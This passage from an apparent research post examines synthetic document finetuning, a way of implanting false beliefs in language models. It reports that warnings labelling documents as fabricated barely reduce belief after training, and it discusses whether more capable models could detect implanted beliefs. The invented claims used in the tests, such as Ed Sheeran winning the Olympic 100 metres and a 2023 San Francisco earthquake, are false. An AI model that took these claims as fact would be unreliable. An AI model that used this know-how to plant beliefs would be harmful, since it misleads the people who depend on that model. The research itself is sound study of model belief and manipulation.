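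This is good evidence that one 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, does not recover the truth just by reasoning for longer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because a larger model would have more knowledge to draw on in the same amount of reasoning. Qwen3-32B also began to repeat itself after about 1,200 tokens, whereas newer reasoning models can use far more.

### Documents that warn the model

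A model might also resist because it recognises the documents as fake. To teach one model about SDF, Slocum and colleagues trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of the April 2025 blog post on the technique before implanting a claim. In a second test, they put the post in the prompt of a model that already held an implanted belief. Neither intervention reduced belief in the implanted claim.

They then added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Llama could easily identify the documents as false when asked, so it either did not use this ability in training or used it without any benefit.

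In May 2026 researchers reported a stronger version of this result, which they call Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with several sentences saying the story was fabricated. Their main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token.

| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
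|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that support the claim | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than 4 points. Belief was still about as high in a further version, where the documents averaged 1,684 tokens and repeated the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Belief also stayed high despite the warnings in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In this last model, documents that labelled the claim as fiction or as very unlikely raised belief from 12% to over 97%.

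Models can learn from negation when it is part of the claim itself. Belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another after models trained on new documents with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Adding the true version of events to the warnings still left average belief at about 40%.

These experiments contradict a simple version of the resistance hypothesis, in which a model that can tell that a document is false will not learn from it. The 397-billion-parameter model rejected most of the claims when it read the documents in its prompt, but accepted them after training, which only required it to predict the documents' text. The experiments did not compare model sizes under controlled conditions or look for the smallest corpus that works.

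### Whether more capable models could recover the truth

A more capable model might still work out the truth after training. Developers may start training models to question their own beliefs, which would make the reasoning tests on Qwen3-32B outdated. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might use the traces SDF leaves to infer which of its beliefs are false. Probes could already distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements.

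Negation Neglect may give a reason to doubt that SDF will work as well on models that learn better. SDF may work partly because models fail to learn from an obvious warning, and a model that learned better might stop making this mistake.

One reply is that a model's ability to question a fact it firmly believes may be a niche skill that developers have little reason to train, because most tasks go better when a model relies on what it knows. SDF documents also agree with one another, which leaves few contradictions for a model to notice. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found that small models can have more trouble filtering out consistent misinformation than varied errors.

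In a two-stage experiment on Negation Neglect, researchers first trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents with warnings, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the documents' claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before while rejecting the claim. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, its belief in the claim quickly rose. So a model can learn the documents without believing the claim, but ordinary training pushes it towards belief. To resist, a larger model would have to overcome that tendency as well as recognise the falsehood.

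A model can avoid this tendency, though. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend that the false account was true, the model did not believe the claim once the instruction was removed. They suggest that the training changed how the model played a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. A capable model might be protected in the same way if it treated synthetic documents as fiction without being told to.

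In an informal test, one of the researchers behind Negation Neglect finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often recalled the earthquake while reasoning about that year's events, then dismissed it as fiction, in one case as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researcher now suspects that the learning rate was too low. If so, more training might have implanted the belief, but a larger model would also need more training if larger models resist more strongly. Training a smaller model on the same documents at a comparable learning rate would help show whether Kimi K2.5 dismissed the earthquake because of its size.
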